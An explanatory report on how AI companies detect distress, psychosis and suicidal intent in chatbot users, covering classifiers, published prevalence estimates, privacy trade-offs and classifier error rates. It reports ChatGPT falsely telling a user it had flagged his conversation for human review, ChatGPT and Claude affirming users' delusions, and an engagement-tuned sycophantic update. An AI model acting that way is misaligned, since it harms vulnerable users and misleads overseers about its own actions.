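# How AI Companies Infer Their Users' Mental States: Methods, Risks and Rules

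## What it means to infer a user's mental state

Providers, the companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, store their users' conversations, and some automatically scan them for signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. This is a form of mental-state inference, which means concluding from what people write or do that they may have a psychological condition or be in an emotional state they did not mention. A provider may use the conclusion to word a reply more carefully, show a helpline number, keep a note about the user, or count how many users seem to be in distress.

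In an invented example, a woman opens a chatbot at about four in the morning on five nights in one week and writes for an hour each time. She writes that her thoughts are racing and that she can't type fast enough to keep up with them. She says she has a secret mission and must not tell her family about it. She doesn't mention a doctor, medication or a diagnosis.

### Disclosed, observed and inferred

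The woman disclosed the racing thoughts, the mission and the need for secrecy. The provider also observed things she never typed, such as the hour, the number of nights and the length of each session. It can only infer anything further. She may be barely sleeping, the mission may be a delusion rather than the plot of a novel, and she may be in a manic episode, but neither her words nor the server log establishes any of this.

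Privacy regulators use much the same division. In its *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, treated data that users provide, data that companies observe and data that companies infer as separate bases for advertising. The board worried that people lose control when companies infer data, since a company may conclude something that the person "had not actively disclosed". The woman could have kept quiet about the mission, but she has much less control over what a company infers from her hours and her phrasing.

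Even a simple conclusion about a user can be an inference. If she sends a message at 4 a.m., "she isn't sleeping" is a guess, because she may work nights. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk et al., 2026) compared the donated chat histories of 766 people who had also filled in the PHQ-8, a short questionnaire about recent symptoms of depression. People who scored at or above the usual threshold for moderate symptoms held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., against 9.7% for everyone else. The study could not determine why, and listed insomnia, anxious rumination, loneliness, caring for someone, shift work and differences in routine as possible reasons. A difference of 4.5 percentage points between group averages is weak evidence about the mental state of any one user who is awake at 4 a.m.

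### Emotion, symptom, risk and diagnosis

Inferences also differ in how much they assert. "She is excited tonight" describes a passing emotion. A symptom is an experience or behavior that clinicians associate with an illness, though healthy people can have it too. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) guide *Bipolar Disorder* lists racing thoughts, a decreased need for sleep and feeling unusually important among the symptoms of a manic episode. The woman reported one of these, and a reader could infer the other two.

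That is still far from a diagnosis. NIMH describes bipolar I disorder as involving manic episodes that last at least seven days, for most of the day and nearly every day, or that are severe enough to need hospital care. The provider has data on five nights and knows nothing about her days. A clinician would ask about her lifetime symptoms and family history, and might order tests, because thyroid disease and some drugs can produce similar symptoms. Even clinicians sometimes diagnose schizophrenia in people who have bipolar disorder with psychotic symptoms. To avoid that mistake, NIMH advises looking at the course of the illness over days and weeks, not only at the present symptoms.

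AI companies generally say they do not diagnose users. Anthropic says in its account of how it handles suicide risk that it does not intend its assistant, Claude, to diagnose or treat medical conditions. OpenAI referred to "possible signs" of psychosis or mania when it published estimates of distress among ChatGPT users in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

A claim about risk is different because it concerns the future. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes how clinicians judge suicide risk. They listen for direct statements about suicide and for indirect ones, such as patients saying they feel like a burden to others. They also weigh circumstances like a recent loss or access to a gun, and many use a standard scale to structure the assessment. Past behavior, especially earlier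 attempts and self-harm, is the best predictor of suicide, but most AI systems have no access to that history.

Suicide risk ranges from self-harm without any wish to die, through a passive wish to be dead, to planning and an attempt, and a person can move in both directions along that range within a single conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die over the next couple of years. By that estimate, about 96 of every hundred people correctly judged to be at high risk would survive that period. Some in the field doubt that clinicians should assign risk levels at all, because people labeled low-risk may act on thoughts they never voiced, and people labeled high-risk may be harmed in psychiatric institutions after the crisis has passed.

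### Classifiers, taxonomies and flags

Providers cannot have staff read every chat, so they use classifiers. In *Protecting the well-being of our users*, Anthropic describes a classifier as "a small AI model that scans the content of active conversations". More generally, a classifier assigns a message, a conversation or a whole account to a category such as "possible suicidal intent". Many classifiers produce a score, and the provider chooses the cut-off above which the category applies.

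A flag is the resulting decision that a message, conversation or account needs different treatment or a review. When Anthropic's suicide and self-harm classifier flags a chat, a banner directs the user to helplines and trained professionals. The classifier flags fictional scenarios centered on suicide as well as signs of real suicidal thoughts, so a novelist writing about suicide may see the banner too. The flag alone therefore establishes nothing about the novelist's state of mind, and problems arise if someone later treats it as though it did.

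A classifier looks for the categories defined in a taxonomy, a written guide that also sets out the replies the provider wants in each category. OpenAI's taxonomy for serious mental health symptoms covers psychosis and mania, as well as milder signals such as an isolated delusion. Its taxonomy for emotional reliance has to distinguish healthy use from exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The woman with the secret mission would fall within OpenAI's mental health categories. Even an accurate classifier built only for suicide and self-harm would probably not flag her, because she has written nothing about either.

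How a study defines a mental health conversation can matter more than the quality of its software. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations and counted the results under two definitions. The narrow definition required an identifiable real person who was explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 0.21% of conversations met it. The broad definition included any conversation with at least some mental health content, whoever it concerned, and 4.90% met it, about 23 times as many. The researchers recommend reporting crises, clinically framed requests and broad emotional conversations as separate tiers.

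Lawmakers face the same difficulty. Several US states now require chatbot providers to detect suicidal expression, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that these requirements leave unclear when a user is expressing suicidal thoughts.

### Three levels of inference

Providers can draw these conclusions at three levels, and arguments about the practice often go astray because people have different levels in mind.

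Within a chat, the model uses the inference to adjust its reply. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example close to the invented case: after two nights without sleep, a user enthusiastically says he has realized he is invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might miss the danger or take the remark as play, and could reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. The company was working on an update that would have the model explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest. This kind of inference may show only in the wording of the reply, without producing a separate label.

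An inference about a person can outlast the chat it came from. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier safety-relevant conversations, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses when a later conversation raises a serious concern. These notes are meant to help because a request that looks harmless by itself can be alarming given what the same user wrote last week. An inference can also lead the company to contact someone else. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult nominate a friend or relative whom the company may notify if its software and its reviewers detect a serious concern.

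At the population level, the provider estimates prevalence, the share of users or messages that fall into a category over some period, without naming any individual.

One classifier can serve all three levels because only the use of its score changes. Suppose it gives the woman's message on the fourth night a high score for possible mania. The provider's software can pass the score to the chatbot, which suggests sleep and a doctor, and then delete the score. It can instead store the score with her account, or count the message in a weekly total. OpenAI already uses its taxonomies both to teach its models how to reply and to measure how often sensitive conversations occur.

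The ethical questions change with the level. If the chatbot misjudges the woman within the chat, she gets a patronizing reply or misses a useful warning, but she can at least answer back. A stored label raises questions she can't settle that way: how long it lasts, who can see it, whether she can correct it, and whether the company may use it for other purposes. A count seems the mildest because nothing happens to her as a result, but software must still examine individual messages to produce it, and calculating a share of users rather than messages requires grouping the labels by account, at least briefly. Whether a population estimate is harmless therefore depends partly on what the provider does with the individual labels after adding them up.

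### Why private conversations reveal more

People have long told search engines and social networks about their troubles. But a search is usually a few words with no follow-up, and people write public posts with an audience in mind. A chatbot replies, asks questions, is available at any hour and at least appears private. Saltz and Leibowicz note that users can form continuing bonds with chatbots and work through intimate thoughts with them before, during and after a crisis.

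Some users tell chatbots things they tell no one else. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's report on her death, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Many people also keep their use of chatbots to themselves. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21. Of those who had turned to chatbots for mental health advice, 63.3% had not told a relative, friend or other trusted person, as Becker's Behavioral Health reported in *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI*.

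Sehgal and colleagues observe that a user may look ordinary in any single exchange, while their history over many months shows them disclosing more, asking for support more often and continuing to return.

How much a provider could extract is less certain. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had one AI model play 240 users and another play the chatbot. Each simulated user had a profile drawn from a US health survey and an instruction to treat personal details as private. A model that had not seen the profiles then read the transcripts, which averaged about 12 user messages, and guessed 21 attributes, including age, occupation, severity of depression and history of counseling. It recovered 33% of the average profile with its first guesses and 41% when it was allowed three guesses for each attribute.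 Longer conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones.

Those figures should be discounted somewhat, because they mix what the simulated users said outright with what they only hinted at, and so don't isolate inference. The simulated users also dwelt on their symptoms more than real people do. The severity of their depression came up in 86% of the chats, compared with 27% of the real counseling transcripts used for comparison. When Sehgal and colleagues tried to predict questionnaire scores from the language of real chat histories, their best model would have ranked a random higher-scoring person above a random lower-scoring one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That model relied on simple counts of word types, and a modern language model might do better. The two studies suggest that a person who comes to a chatbot to talk about her mood may reveal a good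 deal about her mental state in a dozen messages, while someone who mostly asks for help with emails reveals much less.

### Two concerns

One concern is that a provider will fail to notice a person in danger. Saltz and Leibowicz report that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, and a chatbot may be the only support some of them can reach at four in the morning. OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe a message was and that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A company has at least some reason to look for signs of despair if it can recognize them and holds the only record of them.

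The other concern is that inferring a user's mental state creates psychological records that nobody asked for. A stored guess about the woman's sanity could be wrong, remain on file after the episode ends, and reach people she would never have told. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots in general lack protections equivalent to US medical privacy law, and that users disclose intimate matters without clearly knowing what providers keep, analyze or use for training.

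The concerns conflict in the design of the system. On its own, her first night might be an odd conversation with an excited person. To see a pattern across five nights, the provider has to keep some information from the first, before it has much reason to think she is ill. But people who suspect that a chatbot is monitoring them may stop confiding in it. Some people in crisis already avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold.

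## How companies measure distress across all their users

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI did not know how many ChatGPT users were in distress because it was not monitoring for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation, that the company's investigations team searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The first warnings came in March, when chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe.

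OpenAI did track use closely, and by April the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure. When the company tested several updates to its default model on some users, people preferred one version's replies and were more likely to return after using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version flattered people and did too much to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway, then decided to withdraw it two days later when users complained. Nobody had a count of users in apparent distress to weigh against the return rate, though such a count might not have changed the decision.

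The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases are good evidence of a problem, but they can't show how common it is, since reporters mostly hear about people who come forward or whose families sue. The provider holds the conversations, so it can estimate a rate much better than anyone else. This is the main argument for measuring distress across all users, and it holds even for people who dislike the idea of a company checking their conversations for symptoms.

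### The first classifiers

OpenAI had already studied its users' emotions once, on a small part of its traffic. In 2024 it gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT, and when testing ended they told the chatbot "I'll miss you". The new voice prompted a joint study with the MIT Media Lab, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), in which "affective use" means conversations with emotional content.

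The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each a set of instructions to a language model. Five broad ones checked whether a whole conversation suggested loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues or dependence on the chatbot. Twenty narrower ones checked for particular behavior: 12 in the user's messages, six in the chatbot's and two in an exchange between them. The software ran a narrow classifier only if a related broad one had flagged the conversation, which saved computation on the many conversations with little emotional content.

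In the published prompt for a classifier named "Pet Name", the researchers ask a model whether the assistant's last message uses a pet name, such as "honey", "sweetie" or "baby". The model must answer yes, no or unsure, and treat earlier messages only as context. In the sample conversation, a user calls ChatGPT a best friend and the chatbot replies "Neat!" The right answer is no, however attached the user may sound, because the reply contains no pet name. Anyone can check that answer in seconds. It is harder to check whether a conversation hints that the user depends on the chatbot for emotional support, as one of the broad classifiers must decide.

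The software made roughly 36 million classifications from transcripts of more than 3 million spoken conversations, which no person read. The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day. They also attached the labels to internal user identifiers to follow about 6,000 power users over three months. The study therefore produced a dated series of emotional labels for each of several thousand people, which is much more detail than is needed to count users.

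Most of these power users almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The emotional conversations were concentrated in the top tenth of users, and a few people triggered a given classifier in more than half of their conversations. Over the three months, most users' activation rates stayed level or fell, while those of a small group rose. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives had caused the increase.

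The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users. A minority considered ChatGPT a friend, and power users were slightly more likely to. The researchers could compare survey answers with classifier results for about 400 people, and those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This is some evidence that the classifiers' labels reflect something real about users, though the respondents were volunteers who had answered a pop-up.

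The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 finished it. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. On average, participants were less lonely at the end than at the start, but they socialized less. The people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, socialized less and reported more emotional dependence.

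The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have talked more. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial also cannot separate the chatbot's effect from whatever else changed over those four weeks. The trial is more useful for showing that averages hide the people who matter most when measuring distress.

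### Testing the chatbot's side of the conversation

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later used some of the same classifiers on a single case. In May 2025, ChatGPT had spent weeks persuading a user named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. With Brooks's permission, Adler analyzed a transcript of more than a million words in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

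In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, an October 2025 TechCrunch article. Futurism reported that more than 90% of the chatbot's messages affirmed that he was unique.

These labels describe the chatbot's replies, so a company could use them to find dangerous conversations without first deciding whether the user is ill.

 

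The percentages alone don't show that a conversation is harmful, because a chatbot can agree unwaveringly with someone who is right. Adler also already knew that the case he examined had gone badly. Before relying on the classifiers for warnings, a company would need to know how often they flag ordinary conversations.

When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a review or see whether automatic systems have flagged anything. According to the TechCrunch article, OpenAI had called its work with MIT on the classifiers a first step and had not committed to using them in practice.

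### OpenAI's October 2025 estimates

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of distress and outlined its method. The company defines a harm, measures it, checks its definitions with outside experts, changes the model or the product, and then measures again.

Which distressed users a company counts depends partly on the categories it chooses. OpenAI chose three: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. It did not create a separate category for depression because its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. A user who is deeply depressed but never mentions suicide may therefore appear in none of the three counts.

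For each area, OpenAI staff write and refine a taxonomy, and outside clinicians review the definitions. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to the wider project by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising on the approach. OpenAI then applied its categories to real conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety team analyzed a statistical sample of conversations after GPT-5's release in August. The announcement doesn't include the sample size or the classifier prompts.

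Earlier that month Altman had announced that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, as ABC7 News noted in *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Applied to that total, the percentages come to these numbers of people:

| Category | Share of weekly users | Approximate people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
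| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The 0.15% includes only users who gave an explicit sign of planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages also includes hints and suicidal thoughts without a plan. So the number of users who showed any sign of suicidal thinking could be well above 1.2 million.

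Shares of users are larger than shares of messages because one message can be enough to put a user in a category for the week. Comparing the two gives a rough estimate of how many of those users' messages show signs of the problem. If users with possible psychosis or mania sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages would show signs of it. If they sent three times as many, the figure would be about one in 21. OpenAI has not said how many messages these users send, so either figure is possible.

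The three groups add up to 0.37% of users, or about 3 million people, but that total counts some people more than once. OpenAI notes that the categories overlap, since a user may show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance. The number of different people must be between 1.2 million, if the two larger groups are identical and include everyone in the smaller one, and about 3 million, if nobody belongs to more than one group. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 doesn't give a yearly one, because many of the same people may be counted in more than one week.

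OpenAI described its figures as initial estimates and warned that small differences in method can change them significantly because the condition is so rare. Some mental health professionals told the Times that the company may be understating the risk, and pointed to studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking. Those figures don't contradict OpenAI's, because being prone to delusions is a much broader category than showing signs of psychosis in a particular week. But they suggest that a flattering chatbot could harm more people than already show such signs.

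The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened the symptoms. Some of the 560,000 people would have had symptoms without it, and others may have become worse because of it. To separate these groups, researchers would need to follow similar people who do and don't use the chatbot, or at least compare users before and after a change in the model.

### Retraining and measuring again

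OpenAI used the taxonomies to retrain its default model and released the update on October 3. It then estimated how often replies in real traffic fell short of the behavior it wanted. That rate fell by 65% for conversations about severe mental health symptoms and for those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for those about emotional reliance. The announcement doesn't give the rates themselves, so readers can't tell how common the failures were before or after the update.

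The company also tested its models on deliberately difficult conversations. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% on the mental health test, from 50% to 97% on the emotional reliance test, and from 77% to 91% on the suicide and self-harm test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. A new model could score higher on such a test even if it were no better overall. Language models graded the replies under the same policies the company was training its models to follow.

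As a more independent check, clinicians compared more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. That is a substantial improvement, though smaller than one might expect from the automated tests.

News coverage sometimes confused these tests with real use. ABC7 News reported that OpenAI admits ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. The 9% appears to come from the suicide test, on which the new model scored 91%. OpenAI had said that error rates on its hard cases do not represent average traffic.

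OpenAI does not appear to have updated its prevalence estimates, so the public cannot see whether the shares have risen or fallen. In October 2026 it released its first report on teenagers' use. Teens spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News. In nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

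The figures in that story measure time, not distress. A low average can still include a small group of very heavy users, and the study with MIT found most of the emotional conversations in such a group. The break-reminder figure also needs a comparison, because some teenagers would have stopped within five minutes anyway.

### Anthropic's method

Anthropic studies conversations in aggregate with a tool called Clio ("Claude insights and observations"). *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024), the paper that introduced it, applied the tool to one million conversations without requiring staff to read them.

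Clio first uses a language model to extract a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters, and a model writes a summary of each cluster. Clio then discards clusters that contain too few conversations or users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from this kind of summary, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. Finally, another model grades each remaining summary from 1 to 5 on how well it protects privacy.

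If the woman with the secret mission were in the sample, an analyst should see at most a sentence or two about a group of users with similar beliefs. If hardly anyone else had written anything like it, the analyst should see nothing about her. That protects her, but analysts can also miss a new or unusual problem until enough people have it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that identifying details could still slip through several stages, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a whole community without naming any of its members.

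In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic used Clio to study emotional conversations. The company took a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations from two weeks in April 2025 and removed those in which people were mainly producing content, such as stories or cover letters. A classifier then picked out conversations that involved counseling, coaching, relationship advice, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay. That left 131,484, or 2.9% of the sample. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations sampled.

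The 2.9% is not a rate of distress, because it includes people who wanted help with a career change and because the study deliberately left out delusions and extreme patterns of use. Anthropic also did not analyze individual users over time, which made emotional dependence hard to study.

The company also found that people's language tended to become slightly more positive during these conversations, and called the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring. One reason for caution is that the classifier's prompt, published in Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), tells the model to ignore the subject and rate only the emotion expressed. The prompt gives the example "I feel such peace thinking about death", which the model should rate as positive. Someone who grew calmer after deciding to die could therefore count as an improvement.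 Such cases are probably too rare to affect the average, but a safety team would want to find them.

A later study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), dealt more directly with delusions. It examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads people to believe false things, adopt values that aren't theirs or act against their own values. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed evidence that the user was severely vulnerable. In some conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or users' claims to a grand spiritual identity, with replies such as "CONFIRMED".

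The rate of one in 300, or 0.33%, is higher than any of OpenAI's percentages, but this doesn't show that Claude's users are worse off. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, while OpenAI counted users and messages, and "severe vulnerability" is a different category from psychosis, suicidal intent or attachment. Privacy restrictions also meant that Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, so they could not have noticed a pattern in one person's conversations over several nights.

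Among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The cause is unclear, and the kind of person who submits feedback may have changed. Users gave the conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. OpenAI had run into a similar problem with its April update, after giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. If people tend to approve of replies that may harm them, a company can't rely on satisfaction scores to find the harm.

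### What outsiders can check

Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI appear to have published no comparable estimates for their own chatbots, though they may be measuring distress without releasing the results. The public has figures from two providers, which use different categories and units.

AI companies also choose which of their analyses to publish. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, has warned that they are more inclined to publish those that reflect well on them. OpenAI's announcement partly fits this pattern, since it puts the 65% to 80% reduction in poor replies in the subtitle and the prevalence estimates further down. But OpenAI still chose to publish those estimates, which led to headlines about a million suicidal users.

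Researchers without access to company data have had to find other methods, such as simulation. In one study that the MIT Media Lab describes, they used 18 publicly reported cases in which chatbot conversations had worsened someone's symptoms as the basis for simulated conversations, with one chatbot playing the user and another replying. Pat Pataranutaporn, who also worked on the study with OpenAI, presented this as a first step in the absence of better data. Researchers can use simulations to test how a chatbot responds to a person in crisis, but not to estimate how many such people are using it.

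## How often the labels are wrong

OpenAI's estimates depend on a system that flags conversations, and any such system makes mistakes. In a footnote to its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI described a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that belong to the category, and recall, the share of real cases that the system catches. To catch enough real cases, the company has to accept some false alarms. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

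OpenAI didn't publish the precision or recall of its classifiers, or say whether it had adjusted its percentages for their errors, so outsiders can't tell how far off the figures are. A classifier would have to be very accurate for figures this small to mean much.

### False alarms about rare conditions

Recall is also called sensitivity, especially in medicine. Its counterpart, specificity, is the share of people without the condition whom the classifier leaves unflagged. A classifier with 99% specificity still wrongly flags one in every hundred unaffected people, and almost all chatbot users are unaffected.

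As a hypothetical example, suppose that 800 million people use a chatbot in a week and that 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million, really express suicidal intent. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 1.08 million of these people and misses 120,000. The number of false flags among the other 798.8 million depends on the specificity:

| Specificity | True flags | False flags | Precision | Share of all users flagged |
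|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.08 million | 7.99 million | 12% | 1.13% |
| 99.9% | 1.08 million | 799,000 | 57% | 0.23% |
| 99.99% | 1.08 million | 80,000 | 93% | 0.14% |

At 99% specificity, only about one flag in eight is correct. Raising sensitivity to 100%, so that the classifier caught all 1.2 million, would increase precision only from 12% to 13%.

Precision also depends on whom the classifier checks. In a psychiatric clinic where 30% of patients had suicidal thoughts, a classifier with the same 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be right about 97% of the people it flagged. So a company can't assume that a precision figure from a clinical study holds for the general public.

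Chatbot providers have an advantage because many conversations are about things like homework, code or emails, which hardly any classifier would label as a suicidal crisis. Specificity could therefore be much higher across all traffic than on the writing of troubled people. OpenAI's classifiers may well exceed 99.9% specificity, but nobody outside the company can check.

Pinterest has the same difficulty with rule-breaking images and videos. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses a language model to estimate the share of each day's views that go to such content. If 0.1% of views break a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections wrong. The team therefore writes the model's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, as long as the model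 still catches enough real violations.

### Correcting a count

A company that knows its classifier's error rates can work backward from the share of users it flagged to the share who really belong in the category. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and researchers now apply it to language models that grade text, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains:

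true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top line subtracts the false alarms. The bottom line mainly makes up for the missed cases.

Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 0.15% of users. If its specificity is 99.85%, the true rate is zero, because false alarms alone would produce the whole 0.15%. At 99.9%, the true rate is about 0.056%, or 445,000 of 800 million users rather than the 1.2 million flagged. At 99.99%, it is about 0.156%, slightly above the flagged rate, because missed cases outnumber false alarms. A difference of 0.14 percentage points in specificity therefore changes the estimate from zero to more than a million people. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania is even less reliable, since seven false alarms per 10,000 users would account for all of it.

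The calculation supports OpenAI's warning that small differences in method can affect its figures. It doesn't show that the figures are too high, because the company may have corrected them or had people check a sample of the flagged conversations.

The correction also requires measuring specificity very precisely. If reviewers check 3,000 unaffected users and find that the classifier flagged none of them, the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1%. To rule out a rate of 0.01%, they would have to check about 30,000 and again find none flagged. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that used a language model to find pregnant women in police crash reports, warns that for conditions with a prevalence near one in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is close to perfect. The study applied the correction only to reports that an earlier stage had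 picked out, 78% of which were real cases.

A provider can measure precision by having people read a sample of flagged conversations and count the mistakes. Finding the cases the classifier missed is much harder. In the hypothetical example at 99.9% specificity, there is one missed case for roughly every 6,650 unflagged users. Dobi and colleagues reduce the amount of review needed by sampling more heavily from content that Pinterest's other safety models rate as risky, then weighting the results so that they still represent all content views. A chatbot company could do the same, but its staff would be reading private conversations, including many by people who had given no sign of distress. Reducing false labels therefore partly conflicts with the wishes of users who want nobody to read their chats.

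### From messages to users

Errors add up when a classifier checks every message and the company counts users. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless messages and its errors are independent. Someone who sends 20 harmless messages in a week would then have a 0.2% chance of at least one false flag. At that rate, 0.2% of unaffected users would be put in the category, more than the 0.15% that OpenAI reported for suicidal planning or intent. Someone who sends 100 harmless messages would have about a 1% chance.

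In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. A novelist working on a suicide scene may trigger the classifier 20 times in an evening while thousands of other users never trigger it. The same number of false alarms then affects fewer people, but the novelist looks like a persistent case, even though 20 flags with the same cause are little better as evidence than one.

Repetition also affects who gets missed. If a classifier catches half of all suicidal messages, again independently, it will catch about 94% of users who send four such messages but only 50% of those who send one. A count of users will therefore include a larger share of the people who talk about suicide openly and repeatedly than of those who hint at it once. A company could require two flags before counting a user, which would remove many false alarms but miss everyone who mentioned suicide only once.

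### When the label fits the text but not the person

In the calculations so far, each user either belongs in the category or doesn't, and the classifier sometimes gets this wrong. Statisticians call these mistakes measurement error. Validity is the separate question of whether the category captures the condition people think it does.

One user asks for help with a character's suicide note, another jokes that one more meeting will finish her off, and a third asks what to say to a suicidal brother. A classifier that looks for text about suicide can label all three messages correctly under its definition, though none of these users is suicidal. The correction formula can't correct this mismatch, because reviewers who apply the same definition will agree with the classifier.

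Experts also disagree about hard cases. OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the chatbot's replies were desirable. They weren't judging whether users had psychosis or suicidal intent, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of the labels.

*Automated Detection and Classification of Delusion-related Content in Naturalistic Audio Diaries* (Chen, Tauscher and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. Two licensed clinical psychologists read transcripts of audio diaries by people with at least moderate persecutory thoughts. They agreed in only 61.8% of cases on whether a delusion was present, and a third expert then settled their disagreements. They would surely agree more often about ordinary conversations, which rarely contain anything resembling a delusion. But in the conversations that matter most, the number of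 labels counted as wrong depends partly on which expert makes the final decision.

### What counts as a real case

Researchers who build these classifiers need examples of people who have the condition. Clinical interviews are slow and expensive, so many have instead relied on people who say on social media that they have a diagnosis. *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested models trained this way on actual patients.

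Researchers trained three models to recognize schizophrenia from Twitter posts. The first was trained on posts from 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organization, the second on posts from 412 people who said they had a diagnosis, and the third on posts from 153 people whose statements psychiatrists had judged genuine. Each group had a comparison group of similar users. The researchers trained a fourth model on the social media archives of patients with a clinical diagnosis and of healthy volunteers, then tested all four on 20 patients and nine healthy people whose posts they had not used for training.

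| Training data | Score on similar data | Score on patients and healthy people | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support organization | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-declared diagnoses | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Self-declared diagnoses that psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
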